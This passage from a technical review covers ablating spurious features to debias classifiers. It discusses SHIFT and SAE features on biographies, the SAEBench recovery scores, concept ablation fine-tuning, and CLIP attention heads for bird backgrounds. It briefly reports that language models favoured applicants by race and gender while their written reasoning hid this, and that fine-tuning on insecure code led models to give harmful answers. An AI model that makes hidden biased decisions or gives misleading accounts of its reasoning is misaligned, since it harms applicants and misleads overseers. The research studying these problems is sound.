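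Word deletion does as well as SHIFT with retraining when the probe is at layer 1, but 6.6 points worse when it is at layer 4, the layer SHIFT's probe used. One possible reason is that the deletion left first names in the text, and by layer 4 the model may have inferred the person's gender from them. Someone with only the biased training set probably couldn't tell which layer was better, and might have picked layer 4.

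Still, 93.7% is a strong result for such a simple method. The retest used only a different model's embeddings, averaged over each biography. A probe trained on the biased set reached 92.7% after word deletion, while the corresponding oracle reached 89%, a difference that mainly reflects variation between runs.

Professions in Bias in Bios are easy to recognise from vocabulary. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which used the dataset for a different method, flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to make gender competitive as a predictor, because profession words were so predictive.

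How much a classifier relies on gender here also depends on how it was trained. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, the biased probe on Gemma-2-2B already had a profession accuracy of 86%, compared with 67.7% in the original. They report that a large batch size (the number of examples per training step) made the probe rely on gender much less, so increasing the batch size alone might have partly fixed a biased Gemma probe.

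### Whether SHIFT works and whether it is needed

Marks, SHIFT's first author, replied in the comments and agreed with the main criticism that a simpler method can match SHIFT on this task when given the same information. Marks then distinguished two things such a test can show.

The method worked as intended here. It could have failed, for example if the ablation had left enough gender information for the retrained probe to pick up again, but it did not. The retest doesn't change this conclusion.

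The other question is whether SHIFT is better than simple alternatives, and on this task it isn't. Marks thinks people often underrate this point. If SHIFT succeeded here only because ablating the features amounts to deleting gendered words, it may well fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks therefore doubts one argument a defender of SHIFT might make, that there is no reason to expect it to fail on harder problems, where word deletion obviously would.

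There is some evidence that SHIFT does more than that, though Marks calls it very weak. Ablating only the 45 later features still raised accuracy to 84%. The Gemma-2-2B result did not use embedding features either, because the published autoencoders for that model don't cover the embedding. However, a later-layer feature can also be little more than a word detector. Marks concludes that only tests on other tasks can settle this, and researchers have since tried automated versions of SHIFT on other datasets.

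SHIFT would be most useful on tasks where there is no list of words to delete. Marks's example is a language model that might be giving either the answer it considers correct or the answer it predicts a person would consider correct. The two answers are usually the same, so it is hard to collect labelled examples that separate them, and no particular word marks the difference. A person who could interpret the model's features might still tell which kind of answer it was giving. The biography test doesn't show that this would work, because the difference between "he" and "she" is about as easy to interpret as a feature can be.

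### Not having to know the spurious feature beforehand

As Marks also mentions in the reply, SHIFT has one clear advantage over word deletion. To delete gendered words, you have to know that gender is the problem, whereas with SHIFT you could discover the shortcut by noticing that most of the 67 influential features are about pronouns and names.

The spurious feature is also easier to find with attribution here than in the X-ray study by Adebayo and colleagues, where the explanations of ordinary images gave people little reason to suspect a tag. SHIFT computes its scores on the training set, where nearly every biography contains gendered words, so the scores are almost certain to reflect them.

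But the biography test doesn't measure whether people can discover an unknown shortcut, because the researchers created the link between gender and profession and knew what to look for when they judged the features. A proper test would give the 67 features to people who didn't know about the link, along with features from a classifier without a shortcut, and count how often they correctly flagged the spurious ones. Adebayo and colleagues' user study did something similar.

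Simpler methods might also find this shortcut. Counting words in the training set would show that "she" appears in the nurses' biographies and almost never in the professors'. In a later discussion, Marks was unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation like this one, and pointed to results where linear probes had also identified spurious correlations. Marks finds it more impressive that SHIFT can remove a known spurious feature without labelled data that isolates it.

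Word deletion doesn't need such labels either, so the claim is strongest for spurious features that nobody can delete from the input. SHIFT also uses a lot of unlabelled data. Its autoencoders learned from 2 billion tokens of general text, which presumably mentions many male nurses and female professors. That may be partly why gender and profession ended up as separate features. If a spurious feature almost always accompanies the core feature in general text too, an autoencoder might learn one feature for both, and a person couldn't ablate the spurious feature without losing the core one.

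## Feature ablation across language models and tasks

SHIFT's success with professors and nurses was on a single dataset and required researchers to read dozens of features by hand. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues turned the procedure into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal, which anyone can run on other models, tasks and sparse autoencoders. A year later, Karvonen and colleagues made it one of the eight tests in SAEBench, which compares sparse autoencoders (often called dictionaries). The test's results are much more mixed than SHIFT's original result.

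### A rule in place of a person

The test needs texts with two binary labels. For biographies these are profession and gender. For Amazon reviews they are the product category, such as books or CDs, and whether the review is positive. The test then has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on a biased set, in which one label always goes with the other (only male professors and female nurses, for example).
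2. Train a second probe to predict the spurious label, here gender.
3. Rank the SAE features by their attribution to the second probe, using the weight-times-difference formula from the first section, and set the top *n* to zero.
4. Measure the first probe's accuracy on a balanced set and convert it into a recovery score, the share of the gap to the oracle that ablation closed.

SAEBench never retrains the first probe, so the score corresponds to SHIFT's "ablation only" results. It tries values of *n* from 5 to 500 and mostly reports results for 20, which is few enough features for a person to read through.

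The 2024 paper also has a version of the test that stays closer to SHIFT. It takes the features with the highest attribution to the biased probe and uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the human judge. The model is given the five passages that activate each feature most and the five tokens the feature promotes most, and it rates how closely the feature relates to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The test then ablates only the features that the model judges unrelated to the intended label. After some adjustments to the prompt, the model agreed moderately well with the researchers' own labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

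Recovery scores with and without the judge correlate at 0.81, so the judge changes the comparison between dictionaries, but not drastically. SAEBench leaves the judge out to save money and avoid its biases. The correlation doesn't show whether a language model could discover an unknown shortcut, because the prompt names the concepts to look for.

The version without a judge assumes even more, because someone has to suspect gender and have labels for it before training the second probe. Unlike SHIFT, it also needs some examples that break the correlation between gender and profession, or the second probe would learn the same mixture as the first. The test therefore measures how well a dictionary lets someone remove a known spurious feature, but doesn't address how to find it.

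### Which label counts as spurious

On Gemma-2-2B, the biased probes relied more on profession than on gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task for this model, ablating profession features and measuring how well the probe then predicted gender. The table shows their best result with any dictionary.

| Model and professions | Label to keep | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
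| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Profession | 72% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Profession | 63% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Gender | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Gender | 69% | 94% |

The gains are large in all four cases, but the last two rows are not evidence that ablation removes gender bias from Gemma. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test that always ablates whichever label the biased probe already predicts better. This rule is reasonable for comparing dictionaries, since either label can serve as the one to remove. However, it means that "spurious" here refers to the label the probe predicts better and is not a judgement about the task.

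The researchers also selected pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both labels. Ablation can do little to repair a probe that relies almost entirely on one label. The reported scores therefore come from cases where repair was possible in principle.

### How much of the gap ablation closes

Ablating features from a typical dictionary seems to close less than half of the gap. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on a widely used public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features. Average recovery across biographies and Amazon reviews was 0.174 with 10 features ablated and 0.351 with 500. These figures are in line with SHIFT's own result on the same model, where ablating 43 features chosen by hand closed 30% of the gap.

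Few separate results are available for the Amazon reviews. Karvonen and colleagues plot them for Gemma-2-2B and report that their findings about dictionary types from the biographies also hold for the reviews. They didn't run the review experiment on Pythia-70M because its probes identified the product category poorly.

Individual results vary a lot around the averages. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives recovery scores for four pairs of professions, with 20 features ablated, and compares a single dictionary with two ways of combining eight. In bagging, the eight dictionaries start from different random weights and the ensemble averages their outputs. In boosting, each dictionary learns to reproduce what the previous ones missed.

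| Model and dictionary | Professor or nurse | Architect or journalist | Surgeon or psychologist | Attorney or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, single | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M, bagging | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70M, boosting | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-160M, single | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-160M, bagging | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
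| Pythia-160M, boosting | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-2B, single | 0.41 | −0.39 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, bagging | 0.42 | −0.26 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, boosting | 0.59 | −0.53 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

With a single dictionary, recovery was close to zero in four of the twelve cases and negative in two. For architects and journalists on Gemma-2-2B, recovery was negative with every dictionary tested, including a single dictionary with as many features as the whole ensemble. On the same model, the results for professors and nurses alone would have suggested that ablation works.

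The negative scores may reflect only small losses in accuracy. Gadgil and colleagues describe the ablated features as gender-related throughout. If their Gemma probes relied mostly on profession, like those in the 2024 paper, there was little gender bias to remove, and the probes may have started close to the oracle's accuracy. For example, if a probe starts at 86% and the oracle is at 95%, losing five percentage points gives a recovery of −0.56.

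The near-zero scores on Pythia-70M are more surprising, because SHIFT worked well on this model. The model itself can't be the obstacle, since Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy on it from 59% to 90% with one dictionary at one layer. That was slightly better than the 88% they got by combining the older dictionaries from many places in the model. With an oracle at 93%, as in the original experiment, recovery would be about 0.9. Their dictionary was a newer type, TopK, which keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token. Gadgil and colleagues used the standard type on Pythia-70M, trained it on 100 million tokens compared with 2 billion for SHIFT's, and ablated 20 features compared with SHIFT's 55. They found that recovery generally rose as they ablated more features.

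Each of the three models also had a different type of dictionary, so the table can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the dictionary.

### Why some features are easier to remove

Ablation works well if a few SAE features carry all of the spurious information and nothing else. SAEBench offers some evidence on when this happens. On Gemma-2-2B, standard dictionaries had the lowest recovery and Matryoshka dictionaries the highest. A Matryoshka dictionary contains nested smaller dictionaries that must each reproduce the activations on their own, so some features stay general even as the dictionary grows. The advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly.

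For most other types, recovery fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. The researchers attribute this to feature splitting, in which one general feature becomes several narrow ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for female words, while a large one might have separate features for "she", for women's first names and for female relatives, so ablating 20 features covers less of the concept. The limit of 20 isn't the whole explanation, though, since the decline mostly persisted when they ablated more features. A related problem is absorption. If a feature for "actress" already implies a woman, the general female feature may not activate on that word, so ablating the general feature leaves the information in place.

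Redundancy can have a similar effect. Suppose that gender occupies ten equally important features in each of eight dictionaries. Ablating 20 features would remove all ten from a single dictionary, but only a quarter of the 80 copies in the averaged ensemble. Gadgil and colleagues suggest this may be why bagging did worse than a single dictionary on Pythia-70M. But on Pythia-160M, bagging did better than a single dictionary for all four pairs, so redundancy apparently doesn't always matter much. Boosting, which discourages duplicates, had the highest recovery in ten of the twelve cases.

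A dictionary can also reproduce the activations perfectly and still be useless for ablation. Take a toy model with two directions, gender and profession, and a text whose activation is (1, 0), meaning that it contains one unit of gender and no profession. A dictionary with one feature along each direction allows a clean repair, because zeroing the gender feature leaves (0, 0). Now rotate both features by 45 degrees:

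$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(-1, 1)$$

The same activation is now $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} w_1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} w_2$, which still equals (1, 0). Zeroing the first feature leaves (0.5, −0.5), which keeps half of the gender signal and adds a profession signal that wasn't there before. Zeroing both features removes the gender signal, but on other texts it would also remove the profession signal.

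Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use the same rotation to explain a result about models that change with training. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations on text from the models' own previous versions, and compared them with copies trained on the same amount of real text. The original dictionaries fitted the self-trained models less and less well. Training the dictionaries further mostly restored their ability to reproduce the activations, but didn't consistently restore recovery scores.

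On Pythia-160M, part of the reason was that the information had become less concentrated in a few features. A probe that used all the SAE features still classified texts about as well as in the comparison model, but a probe restricted to the best few features did worse. A list of features to ablate may therefore go out of date if the model is updated after an audit, even if the dictionary still appears to fit.

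Each SAE feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the output, and ablation removes only the second. How closely the two directions match may matter too. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces their inner product to equal 1. This improved recovery at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it improved recovery only for dictionaries with more than about 110 features active at a time, and standard training was slightly better below that.

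### A perfect dictionary that scores badly

There is another reason to be careful when comparing dictionaries. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, now recommends against using the test at all. Chanin used artificial data built from 16,384 directions. Because the directions were known, Chanin could construct a dictionary whose features were exactly right and compare it with 35 trained ones. With 10 features ablated, 11 of the trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect one.

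The correlation between recovery and the true quality of the features fell from +0.65 with 10 features ablated to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. A plausible reason is that the number removed is fixed, regardless of how many features encode the spurious concept. In a perfect dictionary, that concept can be a single feature, so removing 500 also removes 499 unrelated ones. A worse dictionary spreads the concept over many features, so more of the removed features encode it. SHIFT avoids some of this damage because a person can stop when no more features look irrelevant to the task.

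Chanin also found that recovery on Gemma-2-2B can fall as a dictionary trains for longer. For two of four dictionaries, it fell even with only 10 features ablated. The 2024 paper reported that recovery rises with longer training, but its dictionaries trained on 200 million tokens, while Chanin's trained on 1.5 billion.

This criticism applies to using recovery to measure dictionary quality. If ablation raises a probe's accuracy on a balanced set from 72% to 91%, the probe has improved, regardless of what the score implies about the dictionary. But the audit weakens the evidence in the previous subsection, because many of the differences between dictionaries reported there are differences in recovery. Recovery also varies between repeated runs on the same dictionary, so with 500 features ablated, two single scores must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be reliable.

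### Simpler baselines and distribution shift

Word deletion matched SHIFT on the original biographies, and SAE features have generally performed poorly against simple methods elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues note that baselines outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

Chanin summarises three negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on small numbers of SAE features and compared them with ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations. The SAE probes did worse when the data were scarce, when the labels were noisy and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs (distribution shift). These are the settings where SAE features should help most if they represent concepts more cleanly. Wu and colleagues found that changing a model's behaviour through SAE features worked less well than prompting or using the difference between two groups' average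 activations. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related classification task.

These results are evidence against the hope that SAE features are a better basis for generalisation even without anyone choosing among them. However, none of them directly tests ablating a spurious feature. A probe trained on a few SAE features may pick up a shortcut as easily as any other probe, whereas in SHIFT a person removes the shortcut.

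### Ablation during training

The methods so far repair a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) introduces a method that intervenes while the language model is being fine-tuned. Concept ablation fine-tuning first identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts, then projects them out of the activations during fine-tuning so that training can't reinforce the model's use of them. This resembles SHIFT's retraining step, except that the language model's own weights change.

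Researchers have tested ablating unwanted directions in a model's activations during training on three tasks. In the best-known task, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation reduced these answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task or requiring changes to the training data. As with SHIFT, someone still has to recognise which directions are unwanted.

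### Race and gender in hiring decisions

If the spurious feature is already known, a sparse autoencoder may be unnecessary. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide whether to interview job applicants. They used real IT résumés and changed only the name to suggest a different race or gender. Earlier studies had found that telling models not to discriminate was enough to remove most bias in such experiments.

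That stopped working once the prompts became more realistic. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Where a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Because the résumés were otherwise identical, these differences are good evidence that the models used race and gender, although their written reasoning gave no sign of it.

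The repair uses one concept direction per attribute at each layer. The researchers found it with the difference-of-averages recipe from the first section, applied to texts about each group, and also rescaled the difference by how much each activation normally varies. With $u$ for this direction and $b$ for the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, they replace each activation $v$ with

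$$\tilde v = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

so that everyone ends up at the midpoint. If the averages for men and women are 2 and 6, every applicant gets 4. Zero ablation would give everyone 0, a value typical of neither group. In preliminary tests it damaged some models, including Gemma-3, so badly that they no longer gave valid answers. The midpoint avoids this in much the same way as mean ablation did for the cow detector.

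Across the open models tested, including Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 and Mistral-24B, the remaining bias was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. In settings with no initial bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

The directions came from short, artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, yet they worked on real résumés inside much longer prompts. This result under distribution shift is encouraging, since an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half of the racial bias in two small models and generalised poorly to new prompt templates.

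The researchers also tested a case that simple word deletion would miss. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, either at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models again became biased, and ablating the race direction again removed most of the effect. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige, but ablating a direction derived from unrelated texts about race would be unlikely to fix a bias based only on prestige.

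The researchers didn't use attribution for this repair, since they knew which attributes to remove and had labelled texts for both. The experiment also measures fairness rather than accuracy. It can't show whether the edited models choose better candidates, because there is no correct answer about which résumés deserve an interview.

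## Bird backgrounds and the attention heads of CLIP

Karvonen and Marks needed example texts about each group to find directions for race and gender. In a model that represents images and text in the same space, a short written description can replace those examples, because researchers can compare it directly with the model's internal parts. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on Waterbirds, a dataset with a known shortcut.

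Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers. In 95% of the 4,795 training images the background fits the bird, so a classifier can do well by telling water from land. The test images form a balanced set with four groups:

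| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 642 | 642 |
| Landbird | 2,255 | 2,255 |

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training on captioned images from the web teaches the two encoders to give matching images and captions similar vectors. To classify a bird, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the closer one. This is called zero-shot classification because it involves no training on the task. CLIP still relies on the background, presumably because most waterbirds in web photos are near water.

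### Splitting the image representation

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from the patches, followed by a small ordinary network (an MLP). Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and a final matrix $P$ turns the total into the image's vector. The vector is therefore a sum:

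$$M(I) = P z_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + \sum_l m_l$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting value, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the contribution of that layer's MLP. A head's contribution is a sum over patches, so we can also see which part of the image it came from.

CLIP classifies an image by its similarity to text, so each head's effect on the decision is the dot product of its contribution with the difference between the two text vectors. Suppose that, for a gull in a forest, the heads that respond to birds add 0.05 to "waterbird" relative to "landbird", and a location head subtracts 0.08. The total is −0.03, so CLIP classifies the gull as a landbird. If the location head's effect averages −0.01 over many images, mean ablation replaces −0.08 with −0.01. The total rises to 0.04, and CLIP correctly classifies the gull as a waterbird.

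These are direct contributions only. A head can also affect the result by changing what later layers compute, and the decomposition leaves that out.

To see which parts matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Replacing the early attention layers also made little difference. The remaining candidates were the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in ViT-L, the middle-sized model.

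### Describing each head in words

The researchers' algorithm, TextSpan, describes a head by finding texts that account for most of the variation in its output. It starts with 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT and a large set of images, and then works as follows:

1. Multiply the vector for each description by the head's contribution for each image.
2. Pick the description whose products vary most from image to image.
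3. Remove that description's direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, up to 60 per head.

The third step stops the algorithm from picking descriptions that largely repeat earlier ones, such as "seaside" after "beach". With 60 descriptions for each head, and everything outside those directions replaced by its average, ViT-L still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% originally.

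Some heads were quite specialised. The top descriptions for one were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", while those for another all referred to the number of objects. Head 2 in layer 22 had "urban park greenery", "cozy home interior" and "tranquil boating on a lake", so the researchers labelled it a location head. Other heads had unrelated descriptions, such as one whose descriptions mentioned dogs, toddlers and a waterfront.

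Only an ablation can show whether CLIP uses a given head to classify birds.

### Ablating the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions and marked the heads that seemed to represent places or geography. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads, without retraining anything. The table shows accuracy before and after the ablation for the three model sizes.

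| Group | ViT-B (smallest) | ViT-L | ViT-H (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 86.1% → 80.5% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |
| Waterbird, land | 63.5% → 81.6% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Landbird, water | 45.6% → 57.5% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Landbird, land | 96.1% → 94.3% | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |
| Overall | 76.7% → 83.8% | 73.1% → 84.2% | 77.0% → 84.1% |

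The ViT-L result is the best of the three. Worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points, while accuracy barely fell for birds on their usual backgrounds. This is good evidence that the classifier used the location heads and that removing their contribution makes it more accurate when the background is uninformative.

The overall figures for ViT-B are probably wrong. Weighting the four groups by size gives 71.7% before and 77.0% after, while the same calculation reproduces the published figures for the other two models to within 0.1 points.

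Ablation also removed only part of the reliance on backgrounds. ViT-L was 47 points better at landbirds on land than at landbirds on water, and ablation reduced that gap to 22 points. ViT-H recognises only about half of the waterbirds, with or without the location heads. A different threshold between the two labels might help, but the paper doesn't report trying one.

As a control, the researchers ablated ten random heads, five times, and kept the best result. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% for ViT-B, 57.7% for ViT-L and 37.0% for ViT-H. Picking the best of five biases the control upward, and a random set may include location heads. Still, ablating random heads gave ViT-L a 10-point gain, which suggests that not all of the 25-point gain came from identifying the right heads.

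### Vision transformers without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so there is nothing to compare their heads with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, get around this by translating each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They learn one linear map $f_i$ per component by minimising

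$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\ z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \|f_i^\top f_i - I\|$$

averaged over unlabelled images. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to something close to CLIP's own vector for the image. The second keeps each map close to a pure rotation, so that a component that mainly represents shape doesn't appear to represent colour after translation.

They also replaced the human reader with a score. For location, they measured how closely a component's contribution follows the whole model's representation along the directions for the phrases "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They then picked the ten components that scored much higher for location than for birds and set each to its average.

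The researchers rebuilt Waterbirds for this test, leaving out background scenes that already contained birds. The second column of results is the unweighted average of the four groups.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 50.7% → 74.4% | 72.7% → 79.0% |
| DeiT | 73.3% → 81.5% | 87.4% → 91.3% |
| DINO | 80.0% → 91.1% | 90.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 98.6% |
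| Swin | 83.4% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 94.4% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% → 81.4% | 87.5% → 88.7% |

Both figures improved for every model, but the repair lowered CLIP's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land.

The gains for Swin and MaxViT were under 4 points. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that single components in these two models don't respond strongly to any one feature, and that only combinations of components represent a feature. They also divided these models into 134 and 156 components, compared with 65 for DeiT and the two DINO models, so ten components are a smaller share of the total. DINOv2 had little room to improve. The paper gives no result for ten random components, which would have been useful after the earlier control.

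### The background and its link to the bird

A classifier can represent the background without letting it influence the choice of bird. Ideally, a repair would remove only the influence. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, argue that some attention heads represent the background while others let it influence the classification, and that TextSpan's descriptions don't distinguish between them.

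Their method uses only mismatched images, such as landbirds on water. For each image, it finds the head that contributes most to the prediction. It then compares how often each head comes top when CLIP is wrong and when CLIP is right:

$$\text{score}_h = \text{share of wrong predictions} - \text{share of right predictions}$$

If a head comes top in 50% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones, its score is 0.4 and the method treats it as spurious. The reasoning is that a background that contradicts the bird can only push CLIP towards the wrong answer. Heads with strongly negative scores recognise birds. A threshold, which depends on how many heads ever come top, discards small differences.

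To find the heads for the background, the researchers had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird and looked at which heads contributed most to correct answers. These heads differed from the ones they had found by comparing wrong and right predictions. In ViT-B, the main background head was head 6 in layer 11, whereas the comparison had led them to head 10 in layer 10.

Ablating the background heads made CLIP much worse at recognising backgrounds. Ablating the other heads had far less effect, and it also made little difference when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the other heads represent the association between background and bird. That is plausible, but removing a head that carries a small, redundant part of the background information would also do little harm.

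TextSpan's descriptions can mislead. For the association head in ViT-L, it returns "an image with dogs" and "majestic soaring birds", so a person would probably take it for an animal head and keep it. The main background head in the same model is head 2 in layer 22, whose descriptions mention parks and a lake. Someone following the descriptions would ablate that head instead and remove information about backgrounds that CLIP needs for other tasks.

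*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes CLIP's image encoder ignore backgrounds, and reports a "catastrophic collapse" in the encoder's ability to classify them. This loss doesn't matter to someone who only wants to sort birds, but CLIP is a general model that people also use to search for pictures of beaches and forests.

### How much came from ablation

Yeo and colleagues don't stop at ablation. They also strengthen the heads that recognise birds, using differences between waterbirds and landbirds that GPT-4o listed. For each difference they compute a direction $u$ from the text and replace the head's contribution $z$ with

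$$z + \frac{\langle z, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\,u$$

which doubles the part of $z$ that lies along $u$. The table separates the two steps and gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Location heads chosen with TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Ablating association heads only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
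| Strengthening bird heads only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both steps | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both steps, random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the bird heads. Ablation alone added 7 to 13 points, and on ViT-L it did 10 points worse than TextSpan. If the association heads were entirely responsible for linking background to bird, ablating them should have helped more. The random control is much more convincing than the earlier one, because applying the same two steps to random heads hurt performance in all three models.

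With both steps, overall accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.6% for ViT-B, from 72.3% to 84.1% for ViT-L and from 69.5% to 74.9% for ViT-H. The abstract claims a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with other methods that need no training, but in the paper's results the best of those methods for each model is only 1.3 to 10.6 points behind.

The head edits also improve accuracy when combined with training. An ordinary classifier trained on ViT-B's representations of the biased training images had a worst-group accuracy of 35.2%, lower than CLIP's without this training. JTT, a method that gives extra weight to the mismatched images, raised this to 72.3%, and adding the two head edits raised it to 86.4%.

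Results on natural photographs are less encouraging. CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and rare surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Yeo and colleagues reused the association heads they had found on Waterbirds, and accuracy on the rare surroundings rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Ablating the TextSpan heads lowered it by 1.3 to 3.6 points. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and for many of them the surroundings are probably useful evidence. Pasted backgrounds may also exaggerate the possible gain, since nothing else in a Waterbirds image depends on where the bird is.

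### Gender

Yeo and colleagues ran the same analysis on generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. This time the heads for gender were exactly the same as the heads for its link to occupation, so ablating them to remove the link also removes information about gender. They suggest, but didn't test, that the results differ because a background fills much of the image, while gender is a property of the person and takes up less space.

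Their measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and of women, averaged over the ten most biased occupations.

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablation only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Both steps | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both steps, random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

The reduction is large, but using random heads also produces much of it, and nearly all of it in ViT-H. A gap can shrink because accuracy falls for the group that started with higher accuracy, so reporting accuracy for each gender would make these numbers easier to interpret.

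### Ablating SAE features in CLIP

Removing a whole head is fairly coarse, since a head may represent several concepts. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried sparse autoencoder features, the finer units that SHIFT used for biographies. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model.

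To select features, they split the training images by whether the spurious attribute $A$ is present. Feature $j$ is flagged if its average activation $f_j$ is higher with the attribute by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{not } A}[f_j] + \tau$$

The researchers tried values of $\tau$ from 0.000001 to 1 and set the flagged features to zero, one layer at a time. They used validation images to choose $\tau$ under a strict rule and a relaxed one. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they focused on the worst group and accepted a drop of up to 4% in the other groups.

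They ran the test on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task on CelebA was to classify gender, and the spurious attribute was blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images with their standard type of autoencoder.

| Layer | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 22.4% | 22.4% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
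| 0 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 24.6% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 24.1% | 34.0% | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 23.2% | 27.7% | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 36.6% | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 22.4% | 33.2% | 79.4% | 81.1% |
| 7 | 22.4% | 28.7% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
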